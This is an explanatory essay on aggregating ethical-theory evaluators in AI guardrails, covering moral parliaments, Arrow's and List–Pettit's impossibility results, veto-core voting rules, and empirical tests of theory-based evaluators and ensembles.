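*Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023) proposes software called an Automated Moral Parliament. Each delegate represents one theory and consists of three models. A generator writes an answer to a moral question, a modifier rewrites each of the other delegates' answers, and an evaluator scores answers from 0 to 1. For each answer, the system multiplies each evaluator's score by the credence in that evaluator's theory and adds up the results. It then chooses the answer with the highest total.

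The delegates are supposed to believe that proportional chances decide the outcome, but the final step is a credence-weighted average of scores. It therefore has the same problem as any other average, which is how to compare the theories' scales. Unlike a plain average, the parliament also rewrites answers, which could produce better compromises than any evaluator would find among fixed options. Training rewards a modifier for answers that the whole panel scores highly, but gives it a bonus for winning only if the answer also satisfies the modifier's own theory.

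Ouwerx and colleagues tested the evaluators, but not whether the delegates would reach good compromises. They gave Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 answers with human scores for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, then asked them to score 20 more. The squared errors were on average 57.3% lower than when the same models gave one overall score without examples. The improvement could come from the examples, from the separate scores or from both. A single score also can't match three different human scores, however good the model's judgement.

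Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, did run debates, with a system called ADEPT. OpenAI's o3 model played six characters, who made opening statements, replied to one another and voted in secret. A group of English hospitals had 32 ventilators for 58 patients, and the panel had to choose among four policies:

- Reassess: give ventilators to the patients most likely to survive, check every 48 hours, and move a ventilator if a patient gets worse.
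- Lottery: rank patients by prognosis, and break ties with a lottery that favours people from deprived areas and health workers.
- No withdrawal: allocate once by prognosis, and never take a ventilator away to give it to someone else.
- Essential workers: reassess as in the first policy, with extra points for essential workers.

Zohny ran the debate twice and replaced two of the six characters for the second run:

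| Character | First debate | Second debate |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Lottery | Lottery |
| Intensive-care nurse | Reassess | Lottery |
| Consequentialist | Reassess | Lottery |
| Virtue ethicist | Lottery | No withdrawal |
| Catholic bioethicist | Lottery | |
| Care ethicist | Lottery | |
| Deontologist | | No withdrawal |
| Legal adviser | | Lottery |

The lottery policy won by four votes to two in both debates, but with different supporters. Three of the four characters who took part in both changed their votes. In the first debate, the consequentialist argued that reassessment would save six to nine more patients than fixed allocation. In the second, the legal adviser warned that moving ventilators might be unlawful. The consequentialist then took into account lawsuits, lost public trust and harm to staff, and switched to the lottery.

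The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, Zohny's summary of the work, also links the nurse's switch to the legal adviser's warning. That is plausible, but each panel ran only once. The same six characters might have voted differently in a second run, so nobody can separate the effect of the new members from ordinary variation in the model's answers. Zohny adds that the lottery's two wins could reflect o3's own leanings, since o3 played every part. The care ethicist also cited studies inaccurately, and the consequentialist never explained where the new figures came from.

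If debate does change votes in this way, it complicates the use of credences. Suppose the clinic's evaluators debate before voting, and the deontological evaluator persuades the virtue evaluator to raise its score for D from 0.40 to 0.80. D's weighted mean rises from 0.42 to 0.52, enough to block it. If the virtue evaluator had overlooked a fact, the new score is an improvement, but if it merely adopted deontological reasoning, deontology now has more influence than its credence of 0.35 allows. A designer can check for this by recording each evaluator's scores before and after the debate and its reason for any change.

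## What the impossibility theorems rule out

Each of the ranking-based rules described so far has a fault. Plurality voting can split support between similar replies, and the Borda rule can pick a different winner when the assistant drafts more hints. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any rule using only rankings must break at least one of a few reasonable conditions. His theorem also applies when ethical theories take the place of voters.

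### A majority cycle in the clinic

In the original clinic case, W (withhold) wins a majority vote against each of the other replies, and D (disclose) beats H (hint) by 0.65 to 0.35.

Now suppose the deontological evaluator decides that a hint keeps the patient's confidence and also meets a duty to warn, and lowers its score for H from 0.45 to 0.15. The theories then rank the replies, from best to worst, as follows:

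- Consequentialism (0.40): D, H, W
- Deontology (0.35): H, W, D
- Virtue ethics (0.25): W, D, H

D still beats H by 0.65 to 0.35, and W still beats D by 0.60 to 0.40. But H now beats W by 0.75 to 0.25, so the majorities form a cycle even though each theory's ranking is consistent. If a guardrail compares two replies and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins.

Arrow showed that this problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. With more than two options, no rule for combining rankings meets all five of the conditions below. They follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), with theories in place of people:

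- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if every theory ranks one option above another, so does the overall ranking.
- Non-dictatorship: no theory gets its way on every pair of options regardless of what the others imply.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two options depends only on how each theory orders those two.

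### Why the conditions conflict

One way to prove the theorem is to show that the power to settle a pair of options must end up with a single theory. Suppose that consequentialism and virtue ethics always prevail when they agree. In the cycle above, both rank D above H, so the overall ranking must too. The rule then has to place W:

- If it puts W above H, virtue ethics has prevailed alone, because the other two theories rank H above W.
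- If it doesn't, H is at least as good as W. Since D is above H, D is also above W, and consequentialism has prevailed alone, because the other two theories rank W above D.

Either way, one theory has overridden the other two. Suppose virtue ethics did so on W against H. By independence, the rule's ranking of W and H can't depend on where the theories place D, so virtue ethics prevails on this pair whenever the theories divide over it in the same way.

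Weak Pareto extends this power to other pairs. Suppose all three theories rank H above D, and only virtue ethics ranks W above H. Overall, W ranks above H because virtue ethics prevails on that pair, and H ranks above D by weak Pareto. W therefore ranks above D, however the other two theories rank W against D. Repeating this step for the remaining pairs makes virtue ethics a dictator.

The proof doesn't depend on the starting assumption about consequentialism and virtue ethics. By weak Pareto, any verdict all three theories share prevails. If we split the theories into a pair and a single theory, the same argument shows that either the pair or the single theory must prevail without the other.

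### What each rule gives up

| Rule | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory, or a strict order of theories | Non-dictatorship |
| Majority voting on pairs | Social ordering |
| Plurality voting and the Borda rule | Independence |
| Range or variance normalisation over the available replies | Independence |
| MEC with fixed exchange rates | The restriction to rankings: it needs a common unit |
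| The max-risk rule and the highest median | The restriction to rankings: they need comparable levels |
| The Nash product with a fixed disagreement point | The restriction to rankings: it needs a fixed zero point for each theory |

The change in the deontological score for H shows what giving up independence means. No theory's ranking of D and W changed, but their order in the combined result reverses. Under plurality voting, W led D by 0.60 to 0.40 and now trails by 0.25 to 0.40, because deontology's vote moves to H. Under Borda, W's total falls from 0.4 to −0.3, while D's stays at 0.1.

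How often this happens also matters. In *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025) removed one candidate at a time from an election and measured how much the order of the others changed. They compared five voting rules on 1,070 Scottish local elections and on synthetic data, and the Borda rule was consistently the most stable. In the clinic's cycle, though, when the assistant deletes each reply in turn, the Borda rule reverses the order of the other two in two cases out of three, while plurality voting does so in only one. A panel of three theories may therefore behave quite differently from an electorate.

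Maskin argues in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* that independence is too strict because it prevents a rule from responding to how strongly people prefer one option to another. His weaker condition lets the order of two options also depend on how many others each voter ranks between them. Only the Borda rule satisfies this condition together with several standard ones. But for a guardrail, the number of options in between is a poor measure of how strong a preference is, since adding a few drafts of the hint would change it.

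Some designers may be using the Borda rule without realising it. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a reward model trained in the standard way on people's pairwise comparisons ranks responses by their Borda scores, provided it has unlimited data and is free to score each response separately. Training an evaluator this way therefore combines its annotators' views by a voting rule before the guardrail combines the theories.

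### The price of using more than rankings

Arrow excluded the strength of preferences because he thought nobody could meaningfully compare it between people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Amartya Sen took the theorem to show that rankings alone provide too little information for satisfactory social choices. But Sen also proved that measuring the strength of each person's preferences doesn't remove the impossibility unless those measurements can be compared between people.

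The same holds for cardinal theories that share no unit. Normalisation creates one from the available replies, so irrelevant replies can affect the result, as the doomsday action did. MEC with fixed exchange rates orders two replies by their own scores alone. It therefore meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for scores, provided that more than one theory has a positive credence. Its drawback is that the exchange rates have to be justified.

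The lack of a common unit makes combining moral theories as hard as Arrow's problem, but not harder, because Arrow assumed that people lack one too. Marginal Revolution's *The difficulty of cross-theoretical aggregation* (2015) nevertheless calls the problem "actually tougher than Arrow's" because different frameworks have no common understanding of "points". Combining theories is easier in one respect, because credences indicate how much weight each theory should get.

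Comparable grades are enough to avoid the theorem's impossibility result, even without a common unit. Suppose an odd number of equally weighted evaluators label replies as "fine", "doubtful" or "grave". Ranking replies by their median grade meets all five conditions, restated for grades, and the evaluators don't have to say how much worse "grave" is than "doubtful". But they must all mean the same thing by each grade. If their standards may differ widely, the grades carry no more information than rankings, and a close relative of Arrow's theorem applies.

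### Are theories enough like voters?

The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to moral criteria, because a criterion's ranking of given options is fixed, while a person's preferences can change. A voting rule must work for any preferences voters might have, a requirement called unrestricted domain. Deontology's ranking of D, H and W follows from the theory itself, so a rule for combining ethical theories doesn't seem to need to meet this requirement.

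This is a good reply for someone weighing moral reasons, but it is less useful to a guardrail designer. Some related theorems need only a single combination of rankings. They replace independence with neutrality, which requires the rule to treat two pairs of options alike if the theories divide over both pairs in the same way. Critics in social choice reject neutrality because it ignores everything about the options except people's preferences, but an aggregation rule that receives only the evaluators' rankings has no other information, so it can hardly avoid neutrality. An evaluator's verdicts can also change, for example after retraining, even though the theories stay the same.

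A more promising way around the theorems is to look for structure in the disagreement. Suppose the theories differed only over how much to tell the sister. Each would rank one point highest on the line from W through H to D, and rank the other replies lower the further they were from it. Duncan Black showed that majority voting then yields a ranking, given an odd number of equal voters. The clinic's theories don't fit this pattern, because virtue ethics ranks H, the middle option, last. Theories based on different considerations often won't fit it either.

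Relaxing the demand for a full ranking doesn't help much. Allan Gibbard studied rules whose strict preferences are consistent but whose ties need not be. If such a rule meets Arrow's other conditions, each member of some group can veto any strict preference it opposes. If all three theories belong to that group, every pair of the clinic's replies ties, because consequentialism and deontology disagree about every pair.

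Arrow's non-dictatorship condition needs a different justification for theories than for voters. A voter is entitled to a say, whereas the reason to consult a second theory is that the first might be wrong, and that reason weakens as credence in the first rises. Under weighted majority voting, any theory with a credence above 0.5 is a dictator. This seems reasonable at 0.99 but not at 0.51, yet Arrow's condition rules out both.

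### Agreeing on the reasons but not on the verdict

Arrow's theorem applies only to choices among three or more options, so it doesn't cover a yes-or-no decision on one reply. But a similar problem arises when the evaluators vote on reasons as well as verdicts.

Suppose the assistant presents its hint as advice the clinic gives everyone. The guardrail should block this reply if and only if the reply deceives the sister and such deception is wrong.

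| Evaluator (credence) | This deceives | Such deception is wrong | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist (0.40) | Yes | No | No |
| Deontological (0.35) | No | Yes | No |
| Virtue (0.25) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total credence for "yes" | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

The consequentialist evaluator rates the deception as justified because it may get the sister tested. The deontological evaluator finds no deception, because the clinic does give everyone this advice. Each evaluator is consistent, but together they accept both premises and reject the conclusion that follows from them, a problem known as the discursive dilemma.

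List and Pettit, in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. Suppose the questions include two propositions and their conjunction, as they do here, and that a procedure meets three conditions:

- It accepts any combination of consistent individual judgements.
- It gives every judge equal influence.
- It decides each proposition in the same way, using only the judgements on that proposition.

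No procedure that meets the theorem's conditions always produces a complete and consistent set of collective judgements. Giving the ethical theories unequal credences violates the condition that all judges count equally, but this doesn't avoid the problem, because later versions of the theorem replace that condition with the weaker one that no judge be a dictator. List and Pettit (2004) compared the result with Arrow's theorem and found that the two are related but that neither follows trivially from the other.

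As with Arrow's theorem, limiting the disagreement can help. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proved that the problem disappears if the judges can be lined up so that, on every proposition, everyone who accepts it stands to one side of everyone who rejects it. The clinic's three evaluators cannot be lined up this way. The virtue evaluator would have to stand at one end, since it alone votes to block, and whichever evaluator stood in the middle would reject a premise that the other two accept.

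A guardrail can avoid the inconsistency by voting only on the premises and deriving the verdict from them. This gives the clinic a coherent explanation for its decision, but it blocks a reply that theories with a combined credence of 0.75 would permit. The guardrail can instead vote only on the verdict, which follows the majority and lets the reply through but leaves the clinic without a set of reasons that most of the panel accepts.

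If the questions have correct answers, the two methods also make errors at different rates. Suppose three equally weighted evaluators each judge each premise independently and are correct 80% of the time. When both premises are true, voting on the premises blocks the reply about 80% of the time, and voting on the verdict about 70%. When the reply deceives but the deception isn't wrong, voting on the premises wrongly blocks it about 9% of the time, and voting on the verdict about 7%.

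These figures suit the question of whether the reply deceives, which is mostly about facts and language, but not the question of whether the deception is wrong, on which each evaluator is supposed to report its own theory's verdict. It would be better to settle the first question with evidence and then ask the evaluators for their verdicts. If the reply does deceive, the deontological evaluator also votes to block it, and the total rises to 0.60, matching the credence that such deception is wrong. If it doesn't, no evaluator votes to block it. The dilemma disappears in both cases, but it could return if the theories disagreed about two separate moral premises.

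### Permitting and blocking by consent

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies which options a society should permit when its members disagree. Each voter ranks the options and says which ones are acceptable. A voting rule can then permit all, some or none of the options, much as a guardrail can.

They begin with four conditions:

- Independence of other candidates: the decision on an option depends only on which voters approve it.
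- Equality: two options that every voter values equally get the same decision.
- Anonymity: it doesn't matter which voter holds which view.
- Approval monotonicity: an additional approval never causes the rule to block a permitted option.

The only rules that meet all four conditions are approval thresholds, which permit an option if a fixed share of voters approves it. A threshold that no option can reach also counts. If an evaluator approves every reply it scores at 0.5 or below, the max-risk filter is a threshold of 100%, and the k-of-n rules are lower thresholds. A designer who accepts the conditions can therefore choose only how many objections it takes to block a reply. A filter based on average scores is not an approval threshold, because it also uses the sizes of the scores.

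Thresholds can't tell whether the objectors share a strong grievance or barely object at all. To protect minorities, Dong and colleagues propose the disapproval veto core. Let S be a group of voters, n the total number of voters, and B the share of all options that every member of S prefers to option c. The group can block c if none of its members approves c and

B > 1 − |S|/n.

A group's blocking power is therefore proportional to its size. If credences are shares of the vote, deontology has 35 voters out of 100. They disapprove of D and prefer two thirds of the replies to it, which is more than the 65% they need to block it. Consequentialism can block W because two thirds is also more than the 60% it needs. Nobody disapproves of H, so the guardrail permits only H, as under the max-risk rule. But a theory with a credence of 0.01 would have to prefer more than 99% of the replies to D to block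 it. With only three replies, it can't block D, however extreme its scores.

The disapproval veto core can permit options that almost nobody approves, if the objectors prefer different alternatives. The approval-weighted veto core corrects this by dividing the size of the group by the number of voters who approve the option, instead of by n. Small groups keep roughly proportional power, while larger ones gain more. The table shows the share of options that a group can be sure of blocking, however the others vote:

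| Group's share of voters | Disapproval veto core | Approval-weighted veto core |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 11% |
| 35% | 35% | 54% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% |

The approval-weighted version also never permits an option that fewer than half the voters approve.

Dong and colleagues tested the rules on five datasets. CoVal contains people's rankings of four AI responses to ethical prompts, with flags for unacceptable ones. The political data come from surveys about real elections. For the kidney and Moral Machine data, they generated hypothetical transplant recipients and driving policies at random, and estimated votes on them from survey respondents' or countries' moral priorities. The fifth dataset is synthetic. The table counts the cases in which each rule permitted at least one option with the stated fault:

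| Dataset | Cases | Majority threshold: a minority should have been able to block it | Disapproval veto core: fewer than half approved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVal | 319 | 50 | 52 |
| Synthetic | 600 | 115 | 347 |
| Political | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Kidney | 60 | 37 | 60 |
| Moral Machine | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The approval-weighted core had neither fault in any case, but its definition guarantees this, so the experiments mainly show how often the other rules fail. They don't show that the core makes morally better decisions. In CoVal, which is the closest to a guardrail's work, each of the other rules failed in about one case in six.

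The approval-weighted core can permit other responses even when everyone approves one of them. It did so in 132 of the 175 CoVal cases with a unanimously approved response. Dong and colleagues consider this a fault and offer a further filter to correct it. It seems less of a fault in a guardrail meant to leave a range of acceptable replies.

The voters in this work are people or, in the Moral Machine data, countries. Applying its rules to ethical theories is an inference, though a partly justified one. Splitting a theory into two halves with the same scores doesn't change its power, because the halves can block together. Dong and colleagues also assume that voters are honest, an assumption that is safer for evaluators that only score replies than for people who want to win.

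But the veto depends on having alternatives. If a guardrail checks only D, deontology has no other option to prefer. The disapproval veto core would then permit D even if every theory disapproved of it, and the approval-weighted version reduces to a majority vote, which D passes. If the only options are D and W, the disapproval veto core permits both, while the approval-weighted version blocks both.

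Whether a theory can be sure of blocking its last choice under the disapproval veto core also depends on the number of replies the assistant drafts. With three replies, the theory needs a credence above 1/3. If the assistant writes five hints instead of one, making seven replies in all, a credence above 1/7 is enough.

The moral argument transfers least well because theories, unlike minorities of people, have no interests to protect. One could instead defend the veto as insurance in case the theory is true, but then the veto should depend on how wrong the option would be. Yet consequentialism can block W whether it scores W at 0.51 or 0.90.

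### When credences depend on the option

The calculations so far used the same credences for every reply. *Accounting for Context*, by Jazon Szabo and Sanjay Modgil, lets them vary with the situation and the option. Each theory gets a factor between 0 and 1 for how well it can assess a given option in that situation. One of two methods multiplies the theory's credence by this factor and rescales the results to sum to 1. The other takes the smaller of the credence and the factor before rescaling.

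The paper's example is a firefighting robot in a hospital in a blockaded country. The room on the left contains scarce insulin, which could save many lives if the blockade lasts, and the room on the right contains an unconscious patient. The robot can save only one room. It considers two theories:

- Act utilitarianism, with a credence of 0.6, calculates the consequences of each act. It values the left room at 1 and the right room at 0.
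- Two-level utilitarianism, with a credence of 0.4, follows established rules where they exist and calculates otherwise. It values the left room at 4 and the right room at 3.

The left room ranks higher under both theories. But the robot has little computing power, so every assessment that relies on calculation gets a factor of 0.1. Only the two-level theory's assessment of the right room, which is based on a rule about saving lives, keeps a factor of 1.

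For the left room, both credences shrink equally, so rescaling returns them to 0.6 and 0.4. For the right room, 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, which rescale to about 0.13 and 0.87. The expected values are:

- Left: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2
- Right: 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61

MEC therefore sends the robot to the right, against the preference of both theories. This violates weak Pareto, the least controversial of Arrow's conditions.

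Szabo and Modgil prove that such violations are possible for a class of rules. Suppose one theory assigns a higher value to option a than another theory assigns to option b. The result covers any rule that would then choose a under some set of option-specific credences, as long as the context can shift the credences to any values. MEC belongs to this class with either of the paper's methods.

Szabo and Modgil argue that the violation isn't a problem, because it is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Their example is the University of California, Berkeley, where, by their account, each department admitted women at a higher rate than men, but the university as a whole admitted women at a lower rate, because women more often applied to departments that rejected most applicants.

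The comparison explains the arithmetic but doesn't justify the choice. To find out whether Berkeley's departments favoured men, one should compare men and women within each department. Likewise, one should compare the robot's two rooms within each theory, and the left room ranks higher under both.

Another reason to call the violation a defect is that it makes the choice depend on an arbitrary zero point. Suppose the two-level theory valued the rooms at 1 and 0 instead of 4 and 3. For a theory on an interval scale, this changes nothing, and ordinary MEC would make the same choice as before. But with credences that differ between the rooms, the expected values become 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, so the robot goes left.

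Szabo and Modgil rightly worry that the two theories' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both favour the left room on the basis of the same forecast about the blockade. But the robot can allow for this by adjusting the values. If doubts about the forecast halve the value of saving the insulin, the left room is worth 0.5 under act utilitarianism and 2 under the two-level theory. With the original credences, its expected value is 1.1, against 1.2 for the right room. The robot goes right, and it no longer overrides a unanimous preference, because the two-level theory now favours the right room.

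A similar mistake could make the clinic's guardrail choose a worse reply. Suppose D includes an offer of counselling, and the assistant drafts a blunter version without it. Every evaluator scores the blunt version 0.05 higher for risk, which gives it a weighted mean of 0.47. Because the effects of counselling are hard to forecast, the designer multiplies consequentialism's credence by 0.1, but only for D. D's mean then rises from 0.42 to 0.60, because the theory that gave it the lowest risk score now has much less weight. The guardrail blocks D and permits the blunt version, even though D is better. Using the same credences for both replies would prevent this, whatever those credences are.

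An evaluator can also violate unanimity. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model can score one response above another that every annotator preferred. This can happen when the model scores all responses from a limited set of features, because fitting the rest of the data may require getting a unanimous comparison wrong. Context does not justify this kind of reversal. Designers can look for it by checking the evaluator's scores on pairs where all its annotators agreed.

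## How theory-based evaluators and their ensembles behave in tests

The calculations so far assume that each evaluator's scores match what its theory implies. If the deontological evaluator's 0.80 for D (disclose) only reflects the underlying language model's tendencies, a rule that uses the score doesn't take deontology into account. Researchers have tested single evaluators and groups of them, mostly with small or older models.

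### Does an evaluator follow its theory?

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) tried to train a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to follow a chosen theory. They took 680 scenarios that people had disagreed about, each with two possible actions. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through every scenario as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, and they used its choices as the correct answers for each theory.

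In one scenario, a wounded enemy soldier will soon be able to fight again. In the test, the utilitarian answer is to kill the soldier, and the answer under the other two theories is to refuse. Many utilitarians would dispute this, since a general rule against killing the wounded may save more lives. The test therefore measures agreement with Claude's version of each theory.

The theories' answers differed in only 171 of the scenarios. An and Du used 119 of these for training and 50 for testing, and trained a separate copy of the model for each theory. A higher score means closer agreement with a theory:

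| Model | Utilitarianism | Deontology | Virtue ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Trained on utilitarianism | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Trained on deontology | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

Training on virtue ethics only lowered the model's virtue score, so its best result was the 0.586 it started with.

These scores aren't shares of answers. For each theory f, An and Du first calculate s(f), the share of that theory's preferred actions that the model chooses. They then convert the three shares into scores that sum to 1, using a softmax function with a setting τ:

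score(f) = exp(s(f)/τ) / [exp(s(1)/τ) + exp(s(2)/τ) + exp(s(3)/τ)].

A small τ magnifies differences between the shares. The shares can differ by at most 1, so scores as far apart as 0.964 and 0.014 require a τ of about 0.24 or less. If τ was the same throughout, the untrained model chose virtue ethics' actions at most about 25 percentage points more often than either other theory's, a much milder preference than the scores of 0.586 and 0.207 suggest.

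An and Du think the training on virtue ethics failed because the model already leaned toward it, but this explains little, since the model still had plenty of room to improve. They also report the best test score from any point in training, which makes the results look better. The deontological model peaked halfway through and then got worse, so a designer who ran the training to the end would have had a less faithful evaluator.

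The training rewarded vocabulary as well as choices. A correct choice earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 1, while words associated with the theory earned up to 2 more. Even with the full bonus, a wrong choice scored lower than a correct one. But because the words themselves were rewarded, mentions of duties in such a model's output are weak evidence that duties determined its choice.

*MOREBENCH* (2025) examines the reasoning more directly. In one part, models reason within one of five moral theories, with 30 scenarios per theory. Experts in moral philosophy listed points that good reasoning under each theory should include or avoid, and a language model checked the tested models' reasoning against these lists. On four of the theories, the average scores were 65.9% for Kantian deontology, 64.8% for Bentham's act utilitarianism, 58.0% for Aristotelian virtue ethics and 56.7% for Gauthier's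 contractarianism, which bases morality on mutually beneficial agreement. The fifth theory was Scanlon's contractualism.

Scores depended more on the model than on the theory. On virtue ethics, they ranged from 27.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 74.7% for Qwen3-235B. Some of that gap may be an artefact, because companies with closed models tend to release only summaries of the reasoning, and a summary is likely to include fewer of the points on the scoring list. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

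A high score also doesn't show that the verdict follows from the theory. A model can list every consideration a Kantian would raise and then recommend what a Kantian would forbid. In the benchmark's main part, which doesn't specify an ethical theory, models' reasoning scores were only weakly related to their final-answer scores, unless the scores were corrected for length. A guardrail acts on the verdict, so a designer would have to test the verdict separately.

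### Changing the wording

An evaluator should give the same act the same score however someone describes it. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested three small open models on four scenarios. They wrote three versions of each scenario for each theory, making 36 prompts, and compared each model's answers in pairs. To find contradictions, they had Gemini and human annotators translate the answers into formal logic.

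Answers conflicted most often under deontology, in a scenario where a woman with dementia keeps asking for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. Across the three models, 7 of the 9 pairs of answers (78%) conflicted. Over all four scenarios, the entries in the paper's tables add up to 9 conflicting pairs out of 36 for deontology, 7 for utilitarianism and 3 for virtue ethics. The paper prints slightly higher averages for utilitarianism and virtue ethics than these entries imply.

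The 78% probably overstates the problem, because the versions differ in more than wording. One stresses the duty to tell the truth, and another the duty to protect a vulnerable person from harm. Deontologists disagree about how to rank those duties, and the prompts didn't specify a theory. The standard for a contradiction was also strict. In one pair counted as a contradiction, whether the lie was right depended on motives and consequences in the first answer, and on weighing honesty against harm in the second. Most readers would see both as vague versions of the same view.

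Still, small shifts in scores can change the decision. In the clinic case, the credence-weighted mean is 0.42 for D (disclose) and 0.45 for H (hint). If a rephrased enquiry raised the deontological score for D from 0.80 to 0.89, D's mean would rise above 0.45 and the guardrail would hint instead of disclosing. The max-risk rule would pick H either way. A designer can check for this by rewording old enquiries and counting how often the decision changes.

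Consistency alone doesn't make an evaluator faithful. As *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, a model that asserts both a claim and its negation must be wrong about one of them, but a consistent error produces no contradiction. For example, an evaluator that always treated confidentiality as a matter of etiquette would pass every rewording test.

### Three evaluators combined by MEC

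Takeshita and colleagues ran an early test of maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) with working classifiers, using a version of Bogosian's procedure. They fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, a language model far smaller than today's chatbots, on the utilitarian, deontological and virtue parts of a dataset called ETHICS. They then tested the evaluators on another part of ETHICS, which contains commonsense judgements about short descriptions of everyday acts:

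| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Deontological evaluator | 71.5% |
| Utilitarian evaluator | 76.5% |
| Virtue evaluator | 77.1% |
| All three, combined by MEC | 82.3% |

Three doctoral students in philosophy also compared the combined system with Delphi, a model trained directly on commonsense moral judgements. They accepted 14 of the combined system's 16 outputs and 13 of Delphi's. A difference of one output is too small to show that either is better. All three thought neither system would help an expert in ethics, because neither gives reasons.

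The gain of about five percentage points over the best evaluator looks like support for MEC, but ordinary error cancellation could produce it. When three fallible classifiers answer the same question, one classifier's mistake often meets two correct answers. If their accuracies are p₁, p₂ and p₃ and their mistakes are independent, a simple majority vote is right with probability:

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃.

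For these three evaluators, that is about 84.5%, slightly more than MEC achieved. Takeshita and colleagues didn't test a majority vote or a plain average, so their results can't show whether MEC's treatment of moral uncertainty helped. Another useful comparison would be three evaluators trained on the same commonsense data from different random starting points. If combining them helped as much, the ethical theories would not explain the improvement.

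The training data make it less likely that the ethical theories explain the evaluators' behavior. Crowdworkers without special training in ethics wrote the labels in ETHICS. For the utilitarian part, they judged the speaker's well-being, whereas utilitarianism counts everyone affected. Given the sentence "I told my patient's sister about the diagnosis", an evaluator trained on such labels might consider how the speaker fares and ignore the patient and the sister.

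The deontological evaluator may instead miss duties that come from a role. Takeshita and colleagues presented every act to it as the act of "a human", so that it would judge what is permissible for people in general. Much of a clinic's duty of confidentiality comes from its role, and a stranger who happened to know the diagnosis would have a weaker duty to keep it secret.

The test also rewards agreement with common sense, which isn't the same as fidelity to a theory. A strict Kantian evaluator that judged every lie wrong would score lower for applying its theory correctly. Takeshita and colleagues acknowledge this and don't want perfect agreement. They also used 1,000 commonsense examples to set the utilitarian evaluator's cut-off, which gave it some advantage on the test.

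Most importantly, the test left out moral dilemmas and controversial topics. On easy cases the theories usually agree, so their three evaluators in effect give noisy measurements of the same thing. In the clinic case, the consequentialist and deontological evaluators disagree because their theories do. Cancelling one score against the other therefore removes no error, and no label exists to show which rule chose correctly.

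### Ensembles that combine something else

Several systems with similar descriptions don't combine ethical theories. *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment* reports 88.89% accuracy for an ensemble covering 15 sub-theories, where guessing would score about 7%. The ensemble consists of three standard machine-learning classifiers and a fourth that combines their predictions. All four predict which sub-theory best fits a written case, not whether the act should be permitted.

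The dataset has 450 cases, 30 for each sub-theory. Where the researchers found too few real cases, they had the language model DeepSeek write more. DeepSeek also scored how strongly each case fits the three main theories. Removing these scores lowered accuracy to 85.56%, and using only the text of the case lowered it to 77.78%. All the reported accuracies are multiples of 1/90, which suggests a test set of 90 cases. If so, removing the theory scores led to three fewer correct answers.

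How well a theory fits a story is not evidence of whether the theory is true, so designers have no basis for treating the output as a set of credences and giving consequentialism more weight in a case that reads as consequentialist. For example, a story about a selfish act may perfectly fit ethical egoism, one of the 15 sub-theories, without giving anyone a reason to be selfish.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, combined several language models' scores for the same theory. Their 42,501 dilemmas came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each model scored how acceptable the conduct was under five standards, including deontology and utilitarianism. The method then works as follows:

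1. Assume that each dilemma is either acceptable or unacceptable under the theory, although nobody observes which.
2. Estimate the probability that it is acceptable from all the models' scores.
3. Use those probabilities to estimate each model's typical score, and its spread, for acceptable and unacceptable dilemmas.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates settle.

Models whose scores separate the two groups clearly get more influence. To compare this method with a simple average, Yuan and colleagues added a fake model that randomly scored each dilemma 0 or 1. The average then agreed with the fake model more than with any real one, while the weighted method's scores barely changed.

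A fake model can change the averaged verdict because the real models' scores stay near the middle. For acceptable dilemmas, the four real models' typical scores average about 0.58. A single 0 from the fake model lowers that average to 0.46, which changes the verdict from "acceptable" to "unacceptable". The weighted method gives no weight to the fake model because its scores look the same for acceptable and unacceptable dilemmas.

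This shows that the method resists a very crude kind of noise. The dilemmas have no correct answers to compare the results with, so the test doesn't show that the results are morally better. The method also judges reliability by agreement, so a model that was right when the others were wrong would lose influence. Yuan and colleagues retrained one outlying model to agree with the rest, which makes a panel more unanimous but gives it less independent information.

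In their results, the scores for deontology and utilitarianism were the least similar of any two standards, but still had a correlation of about 0.55. Either the two theories agree about most everyday quarrels, or the models have trouble telling them apart and so don't apply each one faithfully.

Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Are You the A-hole?*, used the same forum but combined people's comments. They chose 600 posts on which commenters were sharply divided. GPT-5.1 recorded whether each comment implied that the poster had caused harm, intended harm, shown empathy or apologised, and it rated the comment's reasoning. Better-argued and less biased comments got more weight, from 2 for the worst to 50 for the best.

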